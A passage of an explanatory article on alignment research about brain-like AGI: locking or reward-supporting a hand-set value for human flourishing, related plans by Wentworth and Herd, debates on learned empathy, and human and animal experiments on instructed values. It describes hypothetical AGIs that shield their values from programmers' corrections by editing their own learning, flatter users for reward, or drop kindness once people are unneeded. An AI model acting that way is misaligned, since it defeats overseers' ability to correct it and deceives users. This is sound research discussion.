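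The second restriction, a cap on every other value, matters as much as the first. Suppose the value of flourishing is locked at 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the AGI earns an innate reward of 2 on every step while it flatters its users. The value of flattery will climb to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The AGI will then prefer flattery, even though the value of flourishing is still 10. If the programmers set the cap at 5, the value of flattery can't rise above 5, however much reward flattery earns.

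The cap can also give a better habit and a worse one the same value. Suppose one habit always leads to a thought of flourishing, and another does so six times in ten and otherwise leads to nothing of value. If neither habit has a reward of its own, their values should be 9 and 5.4, but the cap sets both to 5.

Byrnes replies that an AGI can do much of its work by foresight, which needs no updates to its desires. Its world-model could still learn that the second habit often fails, and its planner could take that into account. Habits save the AGI from working this out each time, but he thinks programmers can probably keep the desires behind them weak without making the AGI much less capable. Nobody has tested how weak those desires could be.

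The programmers might instead have the AGI learn two values for each thought, one from innate rewards and one from the hand-set value, and cap only the first. The value of flattery would then stop at 5, while the two habits would keep their values of 9 and 5.4. But a habit that both flattered users and led to thoughts of flourishing could reach a combined value of 14, so the programmers would still need to limit the total.

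An AGI might also limit the updates itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires. It might edit its own learning rate, or build a button that undoes updates it dislikes. Byrnes expects most AGIs to want this kind of control, for the same reason that someone leading a long disarmament project would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. This would help if the hand-set value were right, but if the value were wrong, the AGI would be protecting it from the programmers' corrections.

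### Two related plans

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar edit in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a trained AI will contain a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to achieve any goal it is given, and that the AI's concepts will roughly match human ones. Programmers would find the search process and the concept they want it to pursue, then connect the two.

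Wentworth argues that this method removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training gives an AI a different goal from the intended one. The programmers still have to choose the right target. He would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in the AI's own concepts than "human values".

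Byrnes commented that Wentworth's plan also suits an AGI whose search process is written by programmers, as it would be in a brain-like design. Byrnes would make one edit and protect it from later training, while Wentworth expects to retarget the search regularly during training, so that the system doesn't become dangerous before it is retargeted.

Repeated edits would also counter erosion. In the earlier example, an unsupported value of 10 roughly halved in seven visits, so resetting it every seventh visit would keep it between about 5 and 10. An AGI might think about flourishing seven times in a minute, so the resets would have to be automatic. An automatic reset after every visit would be equivalent to a lock, except that Wentworth's programmers would look for the concept again each time, which could catch a change in its meaning.

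One objection to Wentworth's plan shows why some updating has to continue. A reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many shortcuts for recognising a winning position. If its programmers retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be useless, including its table of solved endgames. In reply to a similar point, Wentworth said that a search process can generate new shortcuts for itself. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance between any two points as a guide. A brain-like AGI's learned values are also shortcuts, fitted to the old reward. They would need to change after an edit, and TD learning would change them.

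Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, groups these plans with a third one for agents built from language models. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), he compares them to teaching an alien what "kindness" means. Rewarding good behaviour is like showing the alien many examples of people helping each other, from which it might learn something slightly different, such as "charity". Selecting a learned concept is like reading the alien's mind, waiting until it thinks of kindness, and saying "that!"

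The timing matters, as in Byrnes's plan, so people must be able to pause training to choose the goal. Herd thinks this is likely to work because neural networks have so far improved fairly predictably. He also warns that a concept's meaning can change if any part of the network keeps learning.

A reader objected that goals chosen in this way might not be stable. In the reader's example, Johnny knows that hitting his friends is bad because his mother told him so, but he cares only because he is attached to her. Herd replied that the edit would do more than tell the AI about a goal. It would be as if the mother could change the connections in Johnny's brain so that the thought of hitting became unpleasant in itself. But this doesn't explain what would keep the value in place, because TD learning would wear down the new connections if hitting regularly brought Johnny rewards.

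Herd would rather give an AGI the goal "do what I mean, and check with me" than a complete account of human values, because people could correct it later. Such a goal might also avoid the trouble with fuzzy concepts, if somebody could state it precisely. Byrnes looked for precise versions of several such goals in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) and found none that solved his problem.

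Byrnes got stuck on the difference between advising people and manipulating them. An AGI that never changed anyone's goals could hardly talk to people, since even true information can change what they want. Byrnes argues that people draw the line using an intuition about free will, in which a person's choices have no earlier causes. The better an AGI understood what causes people's choices, the less sense the distinction would make to it. If he is right, locking the value of such a concept would not determine how the AGI applied it.

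### Can a value spread without its own reward?

All these plans assume that a value needs protection. Beren Millidge gives a reason to think some values could arise without any reward aimed at them. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that empathy need not have evolved as a separate ability.

A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it must estimate most rewards from similar situations it has met. Millidge calls the part that does this a learned reward model, and Byrnes treats it as roughly the same as the value function. The brain's activity patterns for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are likely to overlap, because storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would be wasteful. Some of the badness of one's own pain should therefore spread to other people's pain, even if the reward function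 is entirely selfish.

Millidge suggests that an AGI might develop some empathy for people in the same way, if it represented their experiences much as it represented its own. Related concepts that do bring rewards might also support a hand-set value for human flourishing. But this helps only if learning doesn't remove the spillover.

Byrnes set out the problem in a discussion of a talk by Marc Carauleanu, *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*. Carauleanu studies self-other overlap, the use of the same neurons to represent oneself and other people, as a possible way to give AI systems empathy. Byrnes asked him to consider two people and a cookie:

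| Situation | Value beforehand | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| I am about to eat a cookie | 10 | 10 |
| Joe is about to eat a cookie | 2 | 0 |

The 2 is spillover from the pleasure of eating cookies oneself. When Joe eats his cookie, no reward follows, so the value falls towards 0, as an unsupported hand-set value would. Eventually, seeing Joe about to eat a cookie brings no pleasure.

This table of separate values leaves out the overlap that Millidge's argument relies on. With overlap, each cookie a person eats might raise the value of Joe's cookie again. To check, suppose the value of the person's own cookie is the sum of a shared part, "somebody eats a cookie", worth 2, and a personal part, "it's me", worth 8. Joe's cookie has the same shared part and a part for "it's Joe", which starts at 0. Updating either cookie's value changes both of its parts by a tenth of the error.

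When Joe eats a cookie, the value of his cookie falls from 2 to 1.6. When the observer then eats one, the shared part recovers slightly and the value of Joe's cookie rises to 1.62. After ten rounds it is about 0.4, and it keeps falling towards 0 because the "it's Joe" part learns to cancel the shared part. If the brain could not tell the two situations apart, both values would settle at around 5. So overlap preserves the spillover only to the extent that the learner cannot distinguish the situations.

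Byrnes thinks that people easily distinguish between situations that resemble each other. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares tofu and feta, which look alike and are both food. A child who likes tofu may feel positive about feta until the first bite, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. The difference between eating something and watching a friend eat it is even clearer. A good world-model has to distinguish such situations to predict what happens next, and the value function can use the same differences.

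The same argument applies to human flourishing. A capable AGI would learn to distinguish thoughts of flourishing from the rewarded thoughts that resemble them, and better models would probably learn this faster. Millidge himself says that more powerful models might extend empathy more widely but might also draw finer distinctions.

### What might stop the unlearning

Adults do feel empathy, and Carauleanu first suggested that attitudes to risk might help explain why it survives. He cited research in which monkeys gambled for small amounts of juice but became cautious with larger amounts. He reasoned that if people also like small gambles, the appeal of the gamble might outweigh the small disappointment when a friend eats the cookie, so the brain would not correct the overlap.

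Byrnes replied by imagining someone who is indifferent to peanut butter cookies. If a plate of them is labeled and a trusted friend has just confirmed the label, that person won't take one on the slim chance that it is an ordinary chocolate chip cookie. People are even more certain that a friend's cookie is not their own, so there is no gamble to enjoy.

He proposed instead that the brain has special mechanisms to prevent the unlearning. Carauleanu agreed, since evolution would have favored them if empathy helped people survive. He thought tolerance of risk could still be one of these mechanisms, but said he had no model of how it would work.

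Millidge moved towards a similar view when Byrnes raised the problem with him. He said that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where they keep it, the brain may send the prediction error to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies a real positive or negative reward. He also agreed that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the original effect. He sees the effect as a "natural hook" that designers could strengthen through training, rather than a complete solution.

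This brings Millidge close to supporting a change to the reward. He thinks spillover produces the first slight concern for others, but a reward sustains it. Byrnes's person detector, which learns only when somebody is present, would do a similar job. A brain-like AGI would have neither the reward nor the detector unless its programmers built it in.

Another possibility is that empathy lasts because it is useful. A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* argued that being nice brings good results in almost every environment, so people keep predicting that it will. Byrnes answered that people readily drop habits that no longer serve them. As a child he was not allowed to drive, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. By the same reasoning, an AGI that was kind because it needed people's cooperation might stop being kind once it no longer needed that cooperation. The reader's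 explanation is plausible for people, who nearly always need one another, but it is less reassuring about an AGI that could manage alone.

### Learning morality from culture

In 2025 Millidge made a broader case in reply to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He thinks much of the morality relevant to alignment comes from culture, which people learn through their world-models, rather than directly from innate social drives. People extend this morality by reasoning and eventually come to feel the conclusions as their own. Before the eighteenth century, he says, almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarian concern for distant strangers is also recent, yet some people now feel it strongly.

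He considers this verbal, reasoned morality better than instinct, and would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen person. He sees the task as transferring such morality into a value function so that an AI feels it "viscerally".

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine, but he doubts that people absorb culture the way these models do. He thinks innate drives make people want to absorb it, which is why they copy those they admire. He adds that moral movements draw on feelings people already have, such as compassion or a sense of justice, and that nobody campaigns about things that stir no such feelings, such as whether trees have an even number of leaves.

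The history of slavery shows that values can change enormously while innate rewards stay much the same, so a reward function does not fix a person's values by itself. But it doesn't show that the new values last without support from innate rewards. Someone who now condemns slavery may feel bad when thinking about slaves and would lose others' respect by defending it, so innate rewards could be maintaining the value through both compassion and the wish for approval.

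If Millidge is right about how culture works, an AGI that read widely might keep a strong hand-set value for human flourishing because so much human writing supports it. If Byrnes is right, the AGI would learn what people think about flourishing, as it might learn the capital of Uganda, but it wouldn't care about their opinions without some reward that made them matter to it.

### Which mistake would be worse?

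Byrnes, Millidge and Carauleanu disagree less about ordinary TD learning than their examples suggest. None of them shows how a value that the reward doesn't support could survive TD learning indefinitely, so spillover is a weak reason to leave both the reward and the updates alone. A stronger reason to leave the reward alone is that a bad reward may do more harm than a locked value.

Byrnes reports some agreement that over-sculpting would fail in an extreme way. For instance, an AGI that maximised happiness as its reward function measured it might wipe out humanity and fill the galaxy with whatever scored highest. Researchers disagree more about what would happen if the AGI had a fuzzy concept with a locked value. Some expect an equally bad outcome, while others expect the AGI to go wrong gradually, or to produce a future that is good but not as good as it could be. Byrnes leans towards the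 pessimists, though he says he has no crisp argument for this.

Locking a value should be safest in an AGI that works for a short time under familiar conditions, because its concepts would have little chance to shift. It would be riskier in an AGI that kept learning for years. Byrnes expects the second kind to matter most, because he thinks only an AGI that can invent and carry out unfamiliar strategies could protect people from other AGIs that had escaped control.

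He has doubts about both planting a desire by hand and trusting the reward. In *My AGI safety research*, he places the two plans on one spectrum and writes, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks." He objects that a planted desire would give the AGI a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. His main worry about a reward based on human social instincts is that those instincts may work well only in agents that think at human speed and live in a society where nobody has too much power.

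## Experiments on people and animals whose values and rewards disagree

People often start with a value that somebody else has given them. When a friend recommends a restaurant, for example, they judge it partly by the recommendation and partly by the meals they eat there. Psychologists can make the recommendation and the experience disagree by recommending an option and controlling how much reward it gives. Neuroscientists have changed what a rat's body needs after the rat has learned what to avoid. These experiments are the closest to giving a brain-like AGI a value by hand and then letting it learn, though none of them edits a value directly.

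### Advice as a starting value or as a bonus

Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, asked why a single piece of advice can influence people for so long. Twenty-one people each made 168 choices from four decks of cards while in a brain scanner, gaining or losing each time. Two identical decks paid well on average, and the other two, also identical, paid badly. Beforehand, each participant received a form on which an earlier participant had marked one deck. The participants knew that this adviser would earn more if they did well. Sixteen of the twenty-one received good advice.

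Every deck had a twin, so the effect of the advice was easy to measure. Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5 per cent of the time and its twin 21.5 per cent, and they still preferred the recommended deck at the end of the experiment.

Biele and colleagues compared two main explanations. In the "prior" model, advice raises the value that the learner gives the deck at the start, and ordinary learning then takes over. In the "outcome-bonus" model, the learner adds a fixed bonus b to every result from the recommended deck, so gains count for more and losses for less:

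Q(i) becomes Q(i) + α[r + b − Q(i)]

Here Q(i) is the value of deck i, r is the gain or loss, and b is zero for the other decks. This is the TD rule without the term for the value of the next state, because one choice of card has no effect on later ones. The prior model corresponds to setting a value by hand, and the outcome-bonus model to changing the reward. No later term cancels the bonus, so it is not one of the shaping rewards that are equivalent to a starting value.

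Suppose the recommended deck and its twin both pay 1 on average and α is 0.1. One learner starts by valuing the recommended deck at 5 and its twin at 1. Another starts by valuing both at 1 but adds a bonus of 1 to each result from the recommended deck. The table shows how much more each learner values the recommended deck than its twin, on average, as it keeps choosing the recommended deck.

| Times chosen | Lead from a higher starting value | Lead from a bonus |
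|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 44 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

A preference that lasts for 168 choices looks more like the right-hand column. The researchers checked this by comparing models on two statistical criteria, which favour accurate predictions of people's choices and penalise complexity. By the stricter criterion, the outcome-bonus model and a combination of both models did about equally well. The outcome-bonus model was about 40 times more likely than a model in which people learned only from their own results, and the combination was about 30 times more likely. The more lenient criterion favoured the combination. Removing the bonus from the combined model worsened its predictions more than removing the higher starting value did.

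The evidence from individual participants is weaker. In comparisons with eight other models, by the stricter criterion, the prior model was better for an average of about 58 per cent of participants and the outcome-bonus model for about 64 per cent, a difference of one or two people in a group of 21.

In simulations, learners with a bonus usually earned more reward than learners with a higher starting value, even when half of the advice was bad. The higher starting value helped little in the long run after good advice, and after bad advice it kept the learner on the wrong option until the effect wore off. But the bonus did worse when the options were hard to tell apart and the bonus was larger than the real difference between them, because the learner then kept preferring a bad option. An AGI's programmers would face the same risk if they chose the wrong concept and gave it a large reward.

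The brain scans showed a possible bonus signal in a cluster covering the septal area and part of the left caudate. This cluster responded more positively to results after participants had followed the advice, and it responded positively even to losses. The extra response in the septal area did not change between the first and second halves of the experiment. The usual reward signal became weaker in two other regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The advice therefore seems to have added one signal and weakened another, but participants chose when to follow it, so something else about those choices could have caused the difference.

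This is the best evidence from people that an assigned preference lasts because the reward changes. But the participants had good reason to trust their advisers, and they lost nothing by preferring the recommended deck to its twin. A hand-set value for human flourishing might have to last even when other thoughts bring more reward.

### When the instruction is false

Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, created a conflict between instruction and reward by falsely telling participants that a particular option was the most likely, or the least likely, to be rewarded. The participants chose as instructed, even though their experience contradicted the instruction.

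The researchers simulated two ways the brain might produce this result. In both, the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus hold the instruction while the striatum learns from rewards. In the first, the instruction distorts what the striatum learns. In the second, the striatum learns accurately, but the instruction overrides that learning when the person makes a choice. The two simulations reproduced the main behaviour equally well, although only the first leaves the person with a mistaken learned value.

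Doll and colleagues then fitted simpler models to people's choices, and in the model that fitted best, the instruction distorted learning. They call this a confirmation bias because the learner exaggerates results that agree with the instruction and plays down results that don't.

An invented example shows how this could hold a value in place. Suppose that an option pays 1 four times in ten and otherwise pays nothing. An ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.1 will come to value it at about 0.4. A biased learner might use a rate of 0.2 after a win and 0.05 after a loss. Its value will settle where the average rise equals the average fall:

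0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − Q) = 0.6 × 0.05 × Q, so Q ≈ 0.73

This learner will keep treating the option as if it paid almost three times in four, however long it continues, even though neither the reward nor the option has changed. An overriding instruction could have the same effect on choices by adding 0.33 to a correctly learned value of 0.4 each time the person chose.

Biased learning would be a third way to protect a value in an AGI, besides changing the reward and locking the value. But it would work only if some results were favourable. If thoughts of human flourishing never led to reward, learning less from disappointments would only delay the loss of that value.

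A follow-up study, *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011), again found that distorted learning best explained people's choices. It also looked at genes that affect dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. A variant of the COMT gene, which influences dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, predicted how long people kept following the instruction as evidence mounted against it. Variants of two genes linked to the striatum predicted how much the instruction distorted their learning from good and bad results.

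Michael Frank, who worked on both studies, suggested in a 2011 Brown University news release that the bias may be a by-product of a system for learning efficiently. Believing what they are told saves people from having to test a high-voltage warning for themselves, but it is less useful when someone tells them that a slot machine pays well.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and explained the results differently. They tested 126 people and analysed data from the 103 who met their standards for attention and learning. Each participant saw six Japanese characters in three fixed pairs and had to learn which character in each pair was more often correct. The experimenters falsely told participants that one character, D, had the best chance of being correct. In fact, its partner, C,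 was correct more often, and a character in another pair, F, was correct exactly as often as D.

Across 240 training trials, participants chose D over the better C more than half the time. They made this mistake less often as training went on, so the instruction was losing some of its influence. In a later test without feedback, the odds of their choosing D over the equally good F were almost five to one.

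So the replication found the same behaviour but did not support the original explanation. A new model fitted best, in which people learn D's value normally and then add a fixed amount to it whenever they choose. According to this model, the instruction continues to influence people's choices, while the value they learn follows the rewards. The closest AGI design would store a permanent value separately from the learned one, like the plan to have the AGI keep two values for each thought.

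Tardiff and colleagues compared four models, none of which included an outcome bonus. An outcome bonus, which gradually enters the learned value, and a bonus that the person adds at the moment of choice both predict a lasting preference, so a good fit for one is not strong evidence against the other. Their predictions should differ most at the start, when an outcome bonus has had little time to build up. They would also differ if the person stopped believing the instruction, because a bias at the moment of choice could disappear immediately, while a distorted value would take time to unlearn.

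The genetic result only partly replicated. Only participants with two copies of the relevant COMT variant were clearly more biased during training than the others, and there were just 15 of them. Tardiff and colleagues also passed a weak electric current through some participants' heads to stimulate the prefrontal cortex. This group was slower to unlearn the false instruction than people who received a sham treatment, but only early in training. That supports a role for the prefrontal cortex but doesn't show whether it changes learning or choice.

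It is also hard to know how long the effect would last. The training phase took 17 minutes, and everybody received $20 regardless of how well they chose. People might abandon a false instruction sooner if following it cost them money every day for a year. An AGI that kept learning for years would have far more time to discover that acting on its assigned value did not lead to reward.

Different parts of the brain may also respond to an instruction differently. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* examined people learning which of two cues came before something unpleasant. When the experimenters told them the cues had swapped roles, responses in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex reversed immediately, before any new experience. Responses in the amygdala, a region important for fear, did not reverse in this way. If an AGI similarly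 had several learned estimates of value, changing one by hand might leave the others still favoring the old behavior.

### Turning an arbitrary image into a reward

The false instructions were about which option would be rewarded. An experimenter can also tell people what counts as success, which is closer to giving an AGI a new reward.

Molinaro and Collins's *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* reports a 2022 experiment by McDougle and colleagues in which people learned by trying to obtain whichever fractal the experimenters had named as the goal. The fractals were abstract patterns that meant nothing to the participants beforehand. Dopamine-related parts of the brain showed similar learning signals for fractals and for ordinary points. The signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex had been more active as the person took in the goal. But people learned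 less well from fractals than from points, and in one part of the striatum the learning signal for fractals was not statistically significant.

Molinaro and Collins repeated the behavioural result in two online experiments, with 90 and 93 students in the final analysis. The students learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. After a correct answer they saw either "+1" or the goal image, and after a wrong one either "+0" or a different fractal. The goal image changed on every trial in the first experiment and stayed the same in the second. The table shows the share of correct answers. Students who guessed would have scored about 33 per cent.

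| Feedback | Goal image changes every trial | Goal image stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 79% | 79% |
| Goal images | 65% | 76% |

One sentence from the experimenter changed what counted as a good result, so students could learn from a meaningless pattern. They worked out the value of each key through their ordinary learning, without having to be told. A concept-reading reward would work in much the same way.

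Keeping one goal image narrowed the gap between images and points from 14 percentage points to 3. Forgetting which image was the goal cannot explain much of the original gap, because the students had to press a key to "collect" each success and rarely collected the wrong image. Molinaro and Collins think the effort of holding a new goal in mind left less working memory for learning the keys. They also found signs that the images were less rewarding than points. During the second experiment, the students came to like the goal image more than the other fractal.

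*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* proposes that the improvement comes from a change in how people judge success. They first hold a goal in working memory and compare each result with it. With practice, they store a simplified test in long-term memory, with only the features needed to recognise success. In the study's first experiment, accuracy fell as the number of possible goals increased, as this explanation predicts.

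A simplified test is harmless for telling two fractals apart but would be riskier for recognising human flourishing.

The goal images may not have been rewarding in themselves, though. The students presumably wanted to succeed at the task, and seeing the image meant that they had. Its value could have come from the satisfaction of being right or from a wish to cooperate. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people acquire new rewards, describes two ways a neutral outcome can become rewarding. Someone can experience it together with an innate reward, or can see another person pursuing it and adopt the same aim. The review mentions verbal instruction only as a possible third way.

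This matters because Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether a value can last without support from innate rewards. If the fractal image stood for success, and success was already rewarding, the experiment fits Byrnes's view that a learned value needs innate support to last. The students would then stop caring about the image once it no longer meant they were doing well.

Brain scans may not settle the matter, because reward signals are easy to confuse with signals of progress towards a goal. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) reports four studies, one of them with a scanner, in which people had to identify sometimes the best option in a set and sometimes the worst. How well an option fitted the current goal explained both choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. There were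 also separate brain signals for expected reward. A person can evidently pursue one thing while the brain still registers the value of another, so an AGI's old values might persist while a new goal controlled its behaviour.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In the experiments on people, the researchers changed what participants had heard, whereas Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed the state of the animal's body in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*.

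Researchers trained 12 rats with three metal levers. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by sugar water, and the third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt, and the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, even though every previous experience with it had been unpleasant. They ignored the third lever as usual, and their interest in the sugar lever did not increase.

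Ordinary TD learning cannot produce this. If the lever has a learned value of −10, salt is now worth +10 and the learning rate is 0.1, a rat would have to taste the salt seven times before the lever's value rose above zero. These rats had not yet tasted it in their new state. When the researchers gave them the salt solution later that day, the rats showed signs of enjoying it. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted such strong salt since.

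Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a change to the TD model that allows such a reversal. The brain keeps the values it has learned but adjusts them to the body's current state whenever a cue appears:

Motivational value = r + log κ + γV(s′)

The number κ (kappa) represents the relevant bodily need. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the formula gives the ordinary learned value. In one simulation, a cue for salt has a learned value of about −1.3. If κ is 5, its logarithm is about 1.6, so the cue's value rises to about 0.3. The learned value doesn't change, so the dislike returns when κ goes back to 1.

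Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the reward by κ when a change makes something more or less attractive without reversing the reward's sign. Multiplying by a negative number would also turn dislike into liking, but it would reverse the order of preferences, so the saltiest and most disgusting of three solutions would become the most attractive. They consider this unrealistic.

Recordings from the rats' ventral pallidum, a region that helps turn reward signals into motivation, support the model. Neurons there normally fired strongly at a tone that came before sugar, but not at one that came before salt. Once the rats lacked sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again.

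The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it, because the brain still has to know that this lever, and not the third one, has something to do with salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats must have remembered the taste itself as well as how bad it was. A learner could do this by storing what each cue leads to separately from what that outcome is worth. If a lever predicts one mouthful of salt on the next step, γ is 0.9 and a mouthful is worth −10, the lever's value is −9. If the worth of a mouthful then changes to +10, the lever's value becomes +9 without any further experience.

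This arrangement would fit Byrnes's account of the brain. A Thought Assessor could learn to predict a salty taste when the lever appears, and hardwired circuits could treat that prediction as good or bad depending on the body's need for sodium.

In an AGI that worked this way, a change to the reward could take effect immediately, without old values having to wear off first. Setting a cue's value by hand would be much less useful, because the AGI would recalculate it the next time the cue appeared. The salt experiment therefore favours changing the reward over setting a value by hand, if brain-like AGIs share this feature of rats.

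A change in reward may change values immediately only for some kinds of behaviour. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier experiments, rats that lacked sodium often didn't repeat actions that had once brought them salt until they had tasted it again while short of sodium. They suggest that their own rats changed at once because a distinctive object, the lever, had become attractive. An AGI's plans would often resemble the actions more than the lever, so the values of those plans might follow a change in reward more slowly.

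The brain mechanism is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect largely to dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently when the body lacks sodium. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum central to Zhang's account, did not change the animals' appetite for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* instead models an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning agent that tracks how far its body is from a healthy balance. In this model, need is part of the reward itself rather than an adjustment to a value learned earlier.

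In either model, somebody has to specify which outcome satisfies which need. Evolution has done this for rats, so a rat that has never lacked sodium can want salt the first time it runs short. There is no known circuit of this kind for human flourishing that programmers could copy.

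## Conflicts that remain when reward and value agree

Suppose programmers find a reward that supports the hand-set value, so that the TD error for thoughts of human flourishing averages zero and the value stays at 10. The AGI will still get other rewards, its concepts will still change as it learns, and it may start to manage its own values. Any of these could turn it away from flourishing even though the value hasn't changed.

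### Means that become ends

The programmers will probably keep some rewards that have nothing to do with flourishing. A new AGI needs a reason to explore before it understands much, and a curiosity reward supplies one. It also has to charge its battery, which another reward could encourage.

These rewards can cause problems even when they apply to something that serves flourishing. For example, if a step that gathers resources, such as earning money, always leads to a thought of flourishing, which has a value of 10, then TD learning with γ at 0.9 gives the step a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the step also brings an innate reward of 1.5, its value rises to 10.5, which is higher than the value of flourishing itself.

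That would do little harm if the AGI still pursued flourishing afterwards, but it could gather more resources instead. The table compares the two choices, assuming the reward for flourishing keeps the concept's value at 10.

| Innate reward for each gathering step | Gather once, then turn to flourishing | Gather forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 15 |

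If the reward for gathering is above 1, the AGI does best by never turning to flourishing, because it loses only 1 by putting off a thought worth 10 for one step. An AGI that gives more weight to the future loses less by waiting, so the limit is lower. With γ at 0.99, the limit is only 0.1, and a reward that looks negligible beside 10 could keep a long-term planner stuck on gathering.

TD learning has no built-in distinction between means and ends. It stores a value for each thought, and it represents the value of earning money in the same way whether money is a means or an end. Byrnes raised this problem in 2023, suggesting that an AGI reflecting on what to do with its life might settle on one of its useful habits and neglect flourishing. He hoped the AGI would keep valuing the concept of flourishing more than the habits, but the example shows that a small extra reward could close that gap.

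A habit with no reward of its own is safer, because continued learning keeps its value dependent on what it leads to. If gathering resources stops leading to flourishing, or to anything else of value, its value of 9 will fall by half in about seven visits. An AGI with frozen desires would keep valuing it at 9. This is one advantage of supporting the hand-set value with a reward and letting the other values keep adjusting.

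For needs such as charging, the best solution is to make the reward stop when the need is met, as the pleasure of eating fades when a person is full. If charging brings a reward of 1.5 on each of three steps and then nothing, the AGI will charge for three steps and then turn to flourishing. Curiosity is harder to satisfy, since there is always something else to learn, but the programmers could phase out its reward once the AGI understood the world fairly well. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that any agent with goals will want to avoid confusion anyway, because confusion makes those goals harder to achieve. The AGI would then study medicine because it helps people, though it might neglect subjects with no obvious use.

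### When the concept changes

Because the world-model keeps learning, a frozen assessor may come to respond to something other than flourishing. The TD error could still average zero, but the value would now be attached to a different concept. In Byrnes's most extreme example, the assessor ends up responding to something random, and the AGI wipes out humanity to fill the galaxy with paperclips.

If the assessor keeps learning instead, somebody has to keep labeling what counts as flourishing. That brings back the choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting, because new technology could create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant.

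More labels would not settle every case, because people may not know the answer either. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which might improve some of the things people associate with flourishing and make others worse. He also asks what human flourishing would mean for people who had partly merged with computers. Deciding such cases is the problem of concept extrapolation, and the AGI would face it whenever it considered a sufficiently unfamiliar plan.

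An AGI that only looked for the best match to its current concept of human flourishing could reach strange conclusions. It might stop human society from changing, because every change made the match a little worse. Or it might replace people with an endless version of The Sims, a computer game about simulated households. The game would match the concept poorly, but perhaps better than anything the AGI could arrange for real people.

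People extend the concept of flourishing to new cases all the time, which makes doing so look easier than it is. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains that "flourishing" is largely another word for "good", just as "contaminating" a dish with nutmeg is largely a disapproving way to say "seasoning" it. When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it. Those feelings are moral reactions that rest on innate rewards, so the concept seems to give sensible answers everywhere.

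An AGI without human social instincts would have no such reactions to consult. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused old concept with new ones, which would start with a value of zero and leave it indifferent to people. A concept-reading reward lets the AGI consult the assessor's output instead, but in an unclear case that output is only another measure of how well the plan matches the old examples.

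Language models seem to be a counterexample, since they can give reasonable answers about whether a science-fiction scenario involves human flourishing. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such scenarios are not really new to the models. A truly new situation would be as foreign to them as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

Beren Millidge was not convinced. He pointed out that Claude Opus already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions that it must have picked up in training. He saw no clear reason why an AGI could not do the same. He also doubted that people are especially good at this, since an ancient Egyptian would probably think badly of modern morality. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about this part of the argument "kinda wrong" and was still considering it. Byrnes's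 claim about AGIs is therefore less secure than his account of how people use the word.

### Refusing, asking, or wanting to ask

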